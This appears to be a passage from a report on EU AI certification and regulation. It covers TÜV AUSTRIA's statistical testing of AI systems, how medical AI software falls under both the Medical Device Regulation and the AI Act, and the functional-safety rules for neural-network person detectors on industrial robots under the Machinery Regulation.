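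The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 "means of compliance", which are processes, documents or technical tests. To meet the objective of defining performance metrics, the applicant chooses suitable metrics for each task, states the performance it expects on the training, validation and test data, and justifies its choices. The applicant still sets its own threshold, but the certifier can see the reasoning behind it.

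For reliability, the scheme distinguishes three kinds of input. For example, a system that detects vehicles on construction sites should perform well on an ordinary daytime image, keep working when there is heavy dust on the lens, and recognise that it cannot handle a picture from somewhere that is not a construction site. An automated pipeline repeats the tests whenever the developer changes the code or the data.

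The team tried its methods on a vehicle detector and on a system that classifies skin lesions. These trials are evidence that the tools run on real systems, but not that certified systems cause less harm. The scheme has 36 objectives for reliability but only two for safety, and the team had yet to add fairness, for which it found no universally accepted metrics. Large language models would need new requirements and methods because their behaviour depends so much on context. Forster and colleagues also mention an AI certification programme run by the French national testing laboratory LNE, with criteria for ethics, safety, transparency and privacy.

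### TÜV AUSTRIA's statistical test

The testing company TÜV AUSTRIA has audited AI systems in production against its own catalogue, which it has developed with university researchers since 2019. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) explains that under this method, the provider has to define the application domain, set minimum performance requirements based on the risks, and show that the system meets them on independent samples from that domain.

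The domain definition covers how the system's inputs arise, the technical conditions they must meet, and how a tester should draw samples. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without the sampling method. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches on metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. If the tester samples at random, an accuracy of 80% could mean that the system gets every blue part right and every red part wrong. If the sample has equal numbers of each colour, the same accuracy means that the system gets at least 60% of the red parts right.

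The test then has to rule out luck. Suppose the requirement is an accuracy above 90% and the system gets $k$ of $n$ samples right. The tester calculates how often a system with a true accuracy of exactly 90% would do at least as well:

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.9^{\,i}\, 0.1^{\,n-i}$$

For 94 correct answers out of 100, this probability is 11.7%, so the system fails if the tester accepts at most a 5% risk of a false pass. For 188 out of 200, it is 3.2%, so the system passes, although its measured accuracy is 94% in both cases.

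With 200 samples, a system whose true accuracy is 94% would reach the 188 correct classifications needed to pass only a little more than half the time, so a provider has good reason to collect more. Testing accuracy on subgroups requires even more data. A random sample of 200 parts contains about 40 red ones, and the system would have to classify all 40 correctly to show an accuracy above 90% on red parts at the same level of risk.

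Retraining the model invalidates the result, but repeating the test after each update makes it more likely that at least one version will pass by luck. If a provider independently tests twelve monthly versions that all have a true accuracy of exactly 90%, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%.

Schweighofer and colleagues propose dividing the permitted 5% risk among the planned tests. With five tests, each might get 1%. If the first version passes, its 1% carries over and the second version faces a 2% limit. If it fails, the second version's limit stays at 1%. This keeps the overall risk at 5%, but the stricter limits require more test data, which makes frequent updates expensive.

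### Faults the auditors found

The paper also lists typical mistakes from TÜV AUSTRIA's audits, and many of them make a system look better in tests than it is:

- developers trained and tested a system only on data from German-speaking countries, although they intended it for all of Europe;
- images from the same video ended up in both the training data and the test data;
- developers prepared the whole dataset before splitting it, so information about the test data leaked into training;
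- the test set was too small for any firm conclusion;
- developers simulated difficult conditions with image filters instead of collecting real examples.

An early version of a pneumonia detector had such a leak. Its developers randomly split 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients into training and validation data. Some patients had images in both sets, so the model could recognise patients instead of the disease. Its measured performance fell when the developers kept each patient's images in a single set.

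The paper gives no figures for how common these faults are, but they are good evidence that outside audits can be useful, because they are easy to miss in documentation alone. The fault with the filters also applies to the emotion recognition study, whose researchers simulated headscarves and caps by covering parts of the images. They counted the results as evidence of robustness, but TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors might have asked for photographs of people wearing headscarves.

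### Whether to get a certificate now

The best argument for voluntary assessment is that it can lead a company to test things it would otherwise have ignored. The emotion recognition study and TÜV AUSTRIA's audits both found specific, correctable faults. But a company can get much of this benefit by using a catalogue internally, without buying a certificate.

The evidence on buyers' trust is weaker and comes mainly from companies with a commercial interest in certification. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* promotes accredited certificates as independent verification that a company governs AI responsibly. KPMG Canada (2026) explained its own certification by citing questions from boards and regulators, and experience it can share with clients. Buyers clearly need some assurance, since most of the professionals McCormack and colleagues interviewed took their suppliers' compliance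 on faith. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is better than faith because an outsider has examined the supplier's processes, but it doesn't answer the buyer's question about the product.

Certificates for AI systems address whether the system itself is safe, so they can mislead more seriously than certificates that do not. TÜV AUSTRIA advertises "certainty about the quality, safety and suitability" of an application. Schweighofer and colleagues are more careful. Their approach belongs to no accredited scheme, and they call it an illusion to think that performance tests alone can determine a system's risks and qualities. *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025) adds that TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue was not public, so a buyer could not read the full criteria behind the certificate.

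Nessler (2023) warned in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that a conformity assessment that creates false trust in badly tested systems would be "at best naive and at worst grossly negligent". Nessler, who later co-wrote the TÜV AUSTRIA paper, was criticising the draft AI Act, but the warning applies equally to voluntary certificates. Good statistics only partly solve the problem. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no finite test set can guarantee a neural network's behaviour across the unlimited range of real conditions. TÜV AUSTRIA's method narrows that range by defining the domain, so its result is informative only while the customer uses the system within that domain. None of these sources compares how often certified and uncertified systems fail, which would be the most direct evidence of a certificate's value.

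A certificate's value once the harmonised standards arrive depends on the evidence behind it. Test data, records of design decisions and a precise definition of the domain will remain useful under almost any standard, but the verdict may not, because a new standard can require different metrics or a different method of assessing risk. Schweighofer and colleagues expect their approach to meet the coming standards and plan to adapt the catalogue to them, but they cannot know whether it will while the standards are drafts. A company that pays for a certificate now should therefore make sure it receives the evidence in a reusable form.

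The introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) allows a company's management certificate to count within a separate product certification scheme, to avoid duplicate tests. This could save some work, but it does not require a notified body under the AI Act to accept the certificate.

Owners of voluntary certification schemes for AI products still have no common AI-specific guidance on how to design them, so two certificates for similar systems may rest on quite different tests. DAkkS, Germany's national accreditation body, expects ISO/IEC 42007 to provide this guidance in late 2027, about when the AI Act's requirements for Annex III systems start to apply.

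## Medical devices under two laws

Most medical software that uses AI already needs a certificate from a notified body, so its makers know the procedure that many other AI companies have yet to go through. From 2 August 2028, the AI Act will add its own requirements to that procedure. For example, the maker of a program that marks suspected lung tumours on CT scans for a radiologist to check will have to comply with both the Medical Device Regulation and the AI Act, unless the EU first adopts a reform that would exempt medical devices from most of the AI Act.

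### How the program becomes high-risk

The Medical Device Regulation has four risk classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. Class IIb applies if such a decision could lead to an operation or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and class III applies if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A false alarm from the tumour program could lead to an unnecessary operation, which points to class IIb. A notified body might argue for class III because a missed tumour can be fatal. The maker needs a notified body whether the program is in class IIa, IIb or III.

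High-risk status under the AI Act depends on this classification. In June 2025 two groups of national representatives, one for medical devices and one for AI, endorsed joint guidance on how the two laws fit together, the Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025). Under this guidance, the tumour program is high-risk because it is itself a device and must be assessed by a notified body. The July 2026 amendment narrows the definition of "safety component", but this does not change the program's status because it is a whole device, not a component. According to MedDeviceGuide, an online guide for manufacturers, the Commission's draft classification guidelines give software that interprets diagnostic scans as an example of high-risk AI. High-risk status under the AI Act does not move the program into a higher device class.

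If a hospital develops the same program and uses it only in-house, the program can avoid high-risk status, even though it could miss just as many tumours. This is because device law, under certain conditions, exempts in-house devices from assessment by a notified body. The two groups acknowledged the risks of in-house AI and promised further guidance.

### What each law requires

The joint guidance explains that device law covers the risks of medical software but does not explicitly address those specific to AI. The guidance is not legally binding and some of its answers predate the amendment, but its comparison of the two laws is still useful.

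Manufacturers usually meet the device requirements with established standards: ISO 13485 for quality management, ISO 14971 for risk management, and IEC 62304 for the software life cycle, from planning to maintenance. IEC 62304 requires more documentation for software whose faults could cause more serious harm. The Commission has cited the European editions of ISO 13485 and ISO 14971 under the Medical Device Regulation, but these editions give no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

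| Subject | Medical Device Regulation | What the AI Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | A system for the device's whole life, usually under ISO 13485 | Procedures for managing data and other AI-specific subjects |
| Risk management | A continuous process for risks to health and safety, usually under ISO 14971 | Risks to fundamental rights, and risks from bias or poor robustness |
| Data | Sound clinical data that represent the intended patients | Rules on training, validation and test data, including a search for bias |
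| Clinical evidence | A clinical evaluation, with a clinical study where necessary | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
| Human oversight | Safe design, usability and user training | Ways for a person to understand, monitor and overrule the system |
| Logs | Traceability of the device | Automatic records of how the system operates |
| Updates | Notified body approval for changes that could affect safety or performance | A separate test for substantial modifications |
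| Monitoring | Surveillance after sale and reports of serious incidents | Interactions with other AI systems, and breaches of fundamental rights |

Risk management is largely the same work under both laws. ISO 14971 and the draft of EN 18286 define risk in the same way, except that the draft also counts interference with fundamental rights as harm. To cover this, the maker of a diagnostic program mainly has to add harms that don't affect patients' health, such as a breach of their privacy. If the program misses more tumours in women than in men, the missed tumours are already a harm to health under device law.

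The two laws differ more in their data requirements. Device law requires evidence about the finished program, while Article 10 of the AI Act also covers the data used to train it. Suppose a program finds 470 of 500 tumours in a study, or 94%, but only 28 of the 40 scanned on an older type of scanner, or 70%. A careful clinical evaluation under device law should find this weakness. The AI Act would also require the maker to examine whether the training data contained enough scans from that type of scanner, which could explain the weakness and show how to correct it.

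Only device law requires the maker to show a clinical benefit, and the AI Act does not require a clinical evaluation. A program could pass all its accuracy tests without helping any patient, for instance by reliably finding small growths that would never have needed treatment.

Companies described to Hacker and colleagues a conflict over the order of CE marking and clinical evaluation. The joint guidance also bears on this conflict, because it treats a clinical study as real-world testing, which can take place before sale. The main rule on such testing was Article 60 of the original Act, but it covered only the uses in Annex III. The amendment extended it to products under Section A, which gives medical device makers a much clearer legal basis for these studies.

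Tiplu, a medical software company that Hacker and colleagues interviewed, considered human oversight the only really new requirement for device makers. But the Medical Device Coordination Group also lists data governance, record-keeping and transparency as additions to the existing quality system.

Human oversight of the tumour program is fairly easy to arrange because a radiologist looks at the scan anyway. It is harder to keep the radiologist from relying on the program too much, a tendency that Article 14 of the AI Act names. Oversight also does not always include the ability to stop a system. The guidance warns that a highly autonomous surgical system should not allow human intervention during critical parts of an operation if this would put the patient at risk.

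Both laws require cybersecurity, and the AI Act also requires protection against threats such as manipulated training data. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products, high-risk AI systems that meet that law's essential cybersecurity requirements can count as meeting the AI Act's. The amendment repeated this existing rule in the AI Act to make it more visible. Medical devices cannot use the rule because the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover them.

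### Updates and monitoring after sale

If the maker retrains the tumour program on new scans, it has to check the update against both laws. Device law requires the notified body's approval for a change that could affect the certified device's safety or performance. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines independently of device law. The same update could therefore trigger one requirement but not the other.

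The joint guidance offers a way to avoid this. As with other high-risk systems, updates within a plan that passed the first assessment are not substantial modifications under the AI Act. For a device, the plan should include the expected performance and how the maker will validate each new version. The guidance adds that such updates should not count as changes to the certified device under device law either.

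This second conclusion has a weaker legal basis because the guidance is not binding and takes the idea from the AI Act. The guidance also introduces the rule for devices that continue to learn in use, so it is less clear whether device authorities would apply it to a maker that retrains its program in the laboratory and releases a fixed version every few months. In June 2025 an international forum of device regulators was still working on guidance about such plans, and the two groups expected it to become the basis for EU guidance.

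The guidance on devices already on the market is out of date. It treated every unit as a separate product, so a copy of the program sold after the start date would have had to meet the AI Act even if the maker had sold identical copies before. The amendment now protects types and models already on sale, including such copies.

The maker can add the AI Act's monitoring elements to its existing surveillance plan. The main addition is a check, where relevant, on how the program interacts with other AI systems, such as software that sorts a radiologist's scans by urgency. Hospitals must also monitor the program in use and, where relevant, inform the maker of problems.

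For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act requires makers to report a serious incident only if it breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. If an AI program misses a tumour and the patient is seriously harmed as a result, the maker reports this under device law alone. Reporting is therefore less of a burden than SAP's complaint about multiple incident reports might suggest.

### One quality system and one assessment

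The amendment confirms that a manufacturer can include the AI Act's quality requirements in the quality system it already has under device law. The notified body then assesses compliance with both laws through the device law procedure. This is close to Tiplu's suggestion that its notified body add the AI Act to its checklist.

For the tumour program, the notified body audits the combined quality system and examines the technical documentation, including the clinical evaluation and the information on training data. The maker needs only one set of documentation and one declaration of conformity for both laws. If the program passes, the body issues a certificate valid for up to five years, and the maker affixes the CE marking with the body's number.

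A notified body does not necessarily examine the documentation of every device it certifies. For class IIb, device law requires it to check the documentation of at least one representative device from each generic group before issuing the certificate. For class IIa, it must check at least one from each broader category. According to the joint guidance, these sampling rules also apply to AI. That reading probably still holds, because the amendment kept the provisions on examining documentation that it was based on.

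Suppose a maker sells programs that look for tumours in the lung, breast and liver, and all three belong to the same generic group. The notified body could examine the lung program and certify the other two based on the maker's quality system. This might be reasonable for conventional software built in the same way, but it is much less reasonable for neural networks, because each program learned from different scans and could have different weaknesses. A notified body can examine more than the minimum, and it should probably do so when the training data differ.

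The combined assessment also depends on guidance and standards that do not exist yet. The European Union wants the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how manufacturers can build the AI Act's requirements into their existing risk and quality systems. The amendment also obliges the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together. These standards have to build on harmonised standards already cited under both laws. EN 18286 is the only one cited under the AI Act so far, so a joint standard on risk management or data could take years.

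Notified bodies also need to be designated under the AI Act. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate them.

### Which duties the Commission can limit

A combined assessment reduces the number of audits and files but not the number of requirements. To reduce the requirements themselves, the amendment added Article 2(13). It requires the Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties may be limited, and for which AI systems, because product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must also set the conditions and extent of each limit, and it must not reduce the AI Act's overall level of protection.

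This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include risk management, data, human oversight and quality management. For the tumour program, the best candidates are probably general quality procedures, such as document control, and the parts of risk management that concern patients' health. Logs and training data are poor candidates because device law has no close equivalent. The power does not cover monitoring after sale, an otherwise obvious candidate, because that falls under Article 72. Makers can still combine the two monitoring plans.

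Manufacturers may therefore save less than they expect, because the more clearly a duty duplicates device law, the more likely they already do the work and only have to refer to it. An explicit limit would still spare them from convincing each assessor that their existing documents are sufficient.

Manufacturers will also have little time to benefit. Once the Commission adopts the rules, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, which either can extend to six. If the Commission acts on the last permitted day, the rules will take effect between November 2027 and February 2028, six to nine months before the AI Act's requirements apply to devices. To be ready in time, a company will have to start its documentation before it knows which parts it can omit.

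### The plan to move devices to Section B

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a broader reform of device law. An official evaluation had found that the existing rules caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, according to *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service. Article 4 of the proposal, *COM(2025) 1023* (European Commission, 2025), would move both device regulations from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act.

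The tumour program would still be classified as high-risk, but the AI Act's requirements would apply to its maker only if the EU wrote them into device law. The Commission's power to limit duplicated duties would no longer cover medical devices, because it applies only to products under Section A.

The industry association MedTech Europe wants the AI requirements implemented through device law, without duplicate conformity assessment, according to Donawa, a consultancy for device companies. In *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, the law firm Hogan Lovells expects dual compliance to make regulation more complex and delay market access. Delay can also harm patients, for example if a program that finds tumours earlier reaches hospitals a year late.

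The transfer would also help manufacturers by removing a possible bottleneck, because notified bodies would no longer need a separate designation under the AI Act to assess medical devices. Device law could also set more specific requirements than the AI Act, which covers everything from recruitment software to lifts. In an April 2026 opinion, the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, welcomed the reform as a whole by 191 votes to none, with four abstentions.

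Critics object that the existing safeguards could disappear before others replace them. The German Medical Association (2026) demands that the transfer not take effect until specific rules for AI in medical devices apply, warning that a gap would create legal uncertainty and reduce patient safety. When the European Union transferred machinery, it avoided such a gap by requiring replacement rules to apply by 2 August 2028. For Section B products in general, the amendment's preamble states only that the product laws will take over the AI requirements "in due course".

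Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) made a similar objection in March, when Parliament was considering the same transfer as part of the AI Act amendment. The non-profit warned that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but would "no longer be subject to meaningful high-risk obligations". On 3 December 2026 TÜV-Verband said that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. TÜV-Verband's members earn money from such checks, and MedTech Europe's members would save money without them. The German doctors have no comparable stake in how many checks are done.

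The German doctors' condition seems the best way to reconcile the two sides. Moving the program to Section B would do little harm if equivalent requirements for data, logs and human oversight took effect in device law on the same day. Manufacturers would still get a single set of rules. Without this condition, a program that reached the market before those requirements took effect could lack safeguards the EU has already decided are necessary.

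Even then, the transfer could leave out hospitals' duties. According to the preamble, the product laws are expected to take over the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which concern the AI system itself. Hospitals' duties to assign competent staff to oversight and to monitor the program are in Article 26. Device law mainly regulates manufacturers, so lawmakers would have to add these duties to it separately.

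According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the reform would also relax the classification of some devices, end fixed five-year recertification and make notified bodies' timelines more predictable. A change of class could matter as much as the transfer to Section B, because a diagnostic program that no longer needed a notified body would stop being high-risk under the AI Act whichever section device law was in.

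### Where Parliament and the Council stood in December 2026

Parliament had supported moving medical devices to Section B before. On 26 March 2026, it adopted its position on the AI Act amendment, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026). Amendment 44 would have moved the laws in Section A to Section B, according to *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary by the Portuguese technology institute IPN. Parliament accepted a narrower version in the final negotiations with the Council. The regulation both institutions adopted in July moved only machinery and left medical devices in Section A. The law firm Taylor Wessing had predicted in May that device law reform would become the main forum for resolving the overlap.

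Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on that reform on 3 December. *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, says the committee kept most of the Commission's proposal but made some changes. TÜV-Verband criticised AI Act exemptions on the day of the vote, which suggests that the transfer to Section B survived at least in part.

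The committee does not speak for the whole Parliament, and the reform also needs the Council's agreement. RAPS's news briefing *Recon* reported that member states saw "pain points" in the text. The July amendment is therefore the latest position that binds both institutions, and under it the AI Act's requirements will apply directly to medical devices from August 2028.

The maker of the tumour program can safely start with the work it will probably need under either outcome, such as documenting its training data, testing for bias and building automatic logs. Paperwork specific to the AI Act's procedures is less urgent, because the reform could make it unnecessary.

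## Machine learning in machinery safety functions

The July 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, but the AI requirements meant to replace the Act's own do not exist yet. This affects, for example, the maker of a camera system that uses a neural network to detect people near an industrial robot and stops the robot when someone comes close. If the network misses a person, the robot could kill them.

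### How reliable the camera has to be

Stopping a robot when a person comes near is a safety function. Under IEC 62061, the machinery standard based on IEC 61508, engineers choose the function's safety integrity level (SIL) based on how badly the robot could injure someone, how often people are close to it, how likely a dangerous event is and whether a person could get out of the way. A fast robot that people approach several times an hour often requires SIL 2.

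The table shows the limits in IEC 61508 for safety functions that work continuously or are needed more than once a year. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the function unable to protect people, such as a fault that blocks the stop signal.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 11 years |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 114 years |
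| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 1,140 years |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 11,400 years |

Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware faults, such as a broken sensor. IEC 61508 prescribes development and testing techniques, stricter at higher levels, to prevent design errors, including those in software. A network that overlooks a crouching worker in grey overalls fits neither category well, because no part is broken and the code contains no mistake that a reviewer could find.

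The SIL 2 limit still indicates how reliable the network would have to be. If people approach the robot 20 times an hour and the network detects 99.99% of them in time, it misses someone about once every 500 hours, which is 2,000 times the SIL 2 limit. To stay within the limit, it could miss at most one person in 20 million approaches. Proving this by testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a failure.

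A network that misses a person in one image may well miss them in the next, because consecutive images look alike. A single miss is usually harmless if the network finds the person in the next image. If the misses continue for half a second, a person walking towards the machine at 1.6 metres per second gets 80 centimetres closer undetected.

### Why IEC 61508 advises against AI

Sovrano and Masetti (2022) point out in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* that IEC 61508 does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above. AI may make it harder to show that the software meets its specification, has no built-in design faults, is simple enough to understand, behaves predictably, and can be verified and tested. They found the related standards for machinery, railways and the process industry just as strict.

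An engineer can use a technique that IEC 61508 does not recommend, but has to justify it and get the assessor's agreement. The 2010 edition's advice against AI applies only to AI that corrects faults while a system is running. Sovrano and Masetti nevertheless conclude that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures.

The reasons behind the advice also apply to the camera. Engineers have no complete specification of what a person looks like and cannot predict from the code how the network will respond to a new image. The camera's maker would therefore struggle to justify SIL 2 even if the standard did not mention AI.

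Sovrano and Masetti expected IEC 61508 to be harmonised or replaced by 2024. Neither happened, although the IEC has spent several years preparing a third edition.

### Putting a conventional monitor around the network

More recent guidance starts from the AI's role in the system. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to develop safety functions. It divides these uses into levels, and the table shows how those levels apply to the robot.

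| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety function | The network decides when to stop the robot |
| A2 | Belongs to the safety system but cannot make such decisions | The network reports a dirty lens |
| B1 and B2 | Helps develop the safety function, with (B1) or without (B2) automated decisions | An AI tool suggests test cases for the stop function |
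| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The network slows the robot early, so another device has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | The network counts finished parts |

TR 5469 also has three classes of AI technology. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for class I. They are not sufficient for class II, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and methods for achieving them. No such methods are known for class III. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might be in class I. The camera's network probably belongs in class II if its maker stops training it before sale, while a network that keeps learning after it is installed next to the robot would be closer to class III.

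The maker can avoid relying on the network for safety by adding a conventional monitor. For example, a laser scanner could stop the robot whenever anything enters a fixed zone around it, while the network only slows the robot when it sees someone further away. If the network misses a person, the scanner still stops the robot. The network is then at level C, and the maker bases its SIL 2 claim on the scanner.

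This only works if the designer calculates the zone without relying on the network. Suppose the scanner and robot together need 0.6 seconds to stop the robot from full speed and 0.3 seconds from reduced speed. At walking pace, a person covers 96 centimetres in the first case and 48 in the second. If the designer makes the zone only 48 centimetres deep because the network should already have slowed the robot, a person the network misses can reach the robot while it is still moving, so the network is again part of the safety function. A conventional speed monitor could solve this by switching the scanner to the larger zone whenever the robot is moving fast.

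A monitor can also cause unnecessary stops. The laser scanner cannot distinguish a person from a pallet, so the robot stops for both. Avoiding such stops is one of the main reasons to use a network, but the network would then have to be able to overrule the scanner, which puts it at level A1. Conventional monitors suit problems with a simple limit on distance, speed or force. They are much less useful for checking whether the network has recognised a person, since a conventional device that could do that reliably would make the network unnecessary.

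TR 5469 is a technical report without binding requirements, so an assessor cannot certify the camera against it. ISO and the IEC are turning it into a series of technical specifications, TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to BSI, the series covers all types of AI technology and includes details on machine learning. DIN, the German standards institute, describes the requirements as a supplement to existing functional safety standards, so engineers would still need IEC 61508 or IEC 62061.

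ISO/IEC registered the requirements part as a project in May 2024, and DIN still listed it as a project in May 2026. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period for the committee draft of the examples part closed on 11 April 2026. Even when the series is finished, following it will not give a presumption of conformity unless the EU makes it a harmonised standard and cites it.

### When the maker needs a notified body

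The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Makers of most machines can carry out the conformity assessment themselves. Annex I of the Regulation, which is separate from Annex I of the AI Act, lists the exceptions.

Part A of the list contains six categories that always need assessment by a notified body. Two of them concern systems that use machine learning for a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving" behaviour. One covers such systems sold separately as safety components. The other covers machines with such a system built in, but only the built-in system needs the assessment.

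Part B contains 19 categories, including portable chainsaws, metal presses and protective devices that detect people. Makers of these products can do the assessment themselves only if they follow harmonised standards or common specifications that are specific to the category and cover all the relevant requirements.

| How the camera reaches the customer | If it is self-evolving | If it is not self-evolving |
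|---|---|---|
| As a separate safety component | Notified body | The maker alone if suitable standards cover everything, otherwise a notified body |
| Built into a complete robot system that is not otherwise in Annex I | Notified body, for the camera system only | The maker alone |

The meaning of "self-evolving" currently makes little difference for a camera sold separately, because the necessary standards are missing. In January 2025 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on self-evolving safety functions by 20 January 2026, with follow-up work due by 2034 (*Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request*, 2025).

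The older machinery standards do not fill the gap. The European Commission's draft minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), report that CEN and CENELEC had almost finished comparing about 670 of these standards with the new Regulation. The Commission planned to cite them with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. IBF Solutions, which sells CE-marking software, expected the first list of citations before the end of 2026. A camera maker could not rely on a standard for any requirement its restriction excludes.

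When a camera is built into a robot system, who assesses its network depends on the meaning of "self-evolving". If the network is not self-evolving, the maker of the robot system can assess it without a notified body, even if there is no standard for machine learning. The same network could therefore need a notified body as a separate product but not as a built-in part, although a person the camera fails to detect would be in just as much danger.

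### Whether a frozen network is self-evolving

Most manufacturers would freeze a neural network used in a safety function before sale, so its parameters would no longer change in use. The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and experts disagree on whether the term covers a frozen network.

In the written questions and answers from a webinar, published by CEN (2024), one participant argued that "self-evolving" means further learning during operation. The reply was that predictability matters more than the name, so a system that affects a safety function should count as self-evolving if nobody can predict how it will react. Intertek (2025), a testing company, also considers the term much broader than many technologists might assume. Intertek could gain business from a broad reading, but that does not make the reading wrong.

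The wording favours the narrow reading, under which only systems that keep changing after sale count as self-evolving. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* treats machine learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties. If every neural network counted as self-evolving, the second property would add nothing. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to assess hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour, which suggests change after sale.

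The purpose of the rule favours the broad reading. The Regulation prohibits a machine from changing its own settings or rules, including while it is learning, if the changes could create a hazard, so few manufacturers would sell a safety camera that keeps learning freely. If "self-evolving" covered only such cameras, the two Part A categories would apply to hardly any products. A category can also be placed in Part A because of uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks, and that uncertainty applies to frozen networks too.

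The narrow reading is closer to the text, but neither a maker nor an assessor can be sure that a court would adopt it. The Commission's guide to the Regulation was supposed to help. In November 2025 the subgroup working on AI safety functions had 41 members and planned three draft texts by January (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2025). By April 2026 its members held such a "wide variety of positions" that its leader wrote a base proposal for the others to comment on (Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, 2026).

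IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026, on cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibrations and overhead power lines. In October, the editorial group still had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions. The guide will not be binding, but an agreed interpretation would let manufacturers and authorities work from the same assumption.

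The interpretation also affects the camera's design. A self-evolving control system with some autonomy must keep the robot within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. The system must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. For any machine, the log of safety software versions installed after sale must go back five years.

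Under the Regulation, an unplanned change to a machine already in use is a substantial modification only if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk and also requires certain further protection, such as a new guard that involves changing the safety control system. A retrained network that misses more people than the old version did clearly increases the risk. But its maker could argue that the update is not a substantial modification, because the remedy is to restore the old version, not to add a guard. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification does not include a condition about further protection.

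### What the move to Section B changes

The camera fits the AI Act's definition of a safety component because its purpose is to protect people. Under the original Act, the camera's maker would therefore have had to comply with both the Act and the Machinery Regulation. Machinery is now in Section B, so the Act's requirements no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament and the Council can block.

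The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its provisions on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. They must apply by 2 August 2028, when the Act's requirements start to apply to products in Section A.

The amendment sets no earlier date for adopting them. Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend this to four, so the Commission could adopt the text at the beginning of April 2028 and still meet the deadline. Manufacturers might then have only four months with the final wording.

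The new AI requirements will cover only high-risk AI, which under the AI Act means AI in products that need a third-party assessment. If a frozen network does not count as self-evolving and the manufacturer can assess the robot system without a third party, these requirements would probably not apply to the network. How the undefined term "self-evolving" is interpreted could therefore determine both who checks the network and which rules it has to meet.

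Until the Commission cites AI standards under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can gain a presumption of conformity with that regulation's requirements for high-risk AI by following harmonised standards or common specifications under the AI Act. So far this helps very little, because the only standard cited, EN 18286, does not cover the subjects that matter most for the camera, such as data and computer vision.

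The AI Act's standards may also not be enough for a maker to assess a separate camera itself. The Machinery Regulation requires standards specific to the product category for Part B products, but JTC 21 writes its standards for all sectors. A notified body would probably still have to assess the camera until a machinery committee finishes a standard for person-detecting devices that use machine learning.

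### A single rulebook for machines or for AI

For machine builders, the best argument for the move is that engineers already analyse a robot's hazards as a whole. Failing to detect a person is dangerous because of the robot's speed, weight and stopping distance, so it makes little sense to assess the detection network under a separate law. With one set of requirements, builders also need only one technical file and one assessor. The amendment's preamble cites possible overlaps between the two laws and the specific nature of the machinery sector.

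The move also means that notified bodies for machinery do not need a separate designation under the AI Act. But that designation would have tested whether a body was competent to assess machine learning on images. The Machinery Regulation requires staff with suitable knowledge for each product category, but it does not distinguish between types of AI.

The argument against the move is that the same technology now falls under different rules depending on where the customer installs it. Suppose a company sells the same person-detecting network for robots and lift doors. Lifts are still in Section A, so the AI Act applies directly to the lift version, while the robot version will follow the Commission's new machinery rules. The company may have to use different standards and convince different assessors, even though much of the test data is the same. If every sector got its own rules, few common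 rules for AI would remain.

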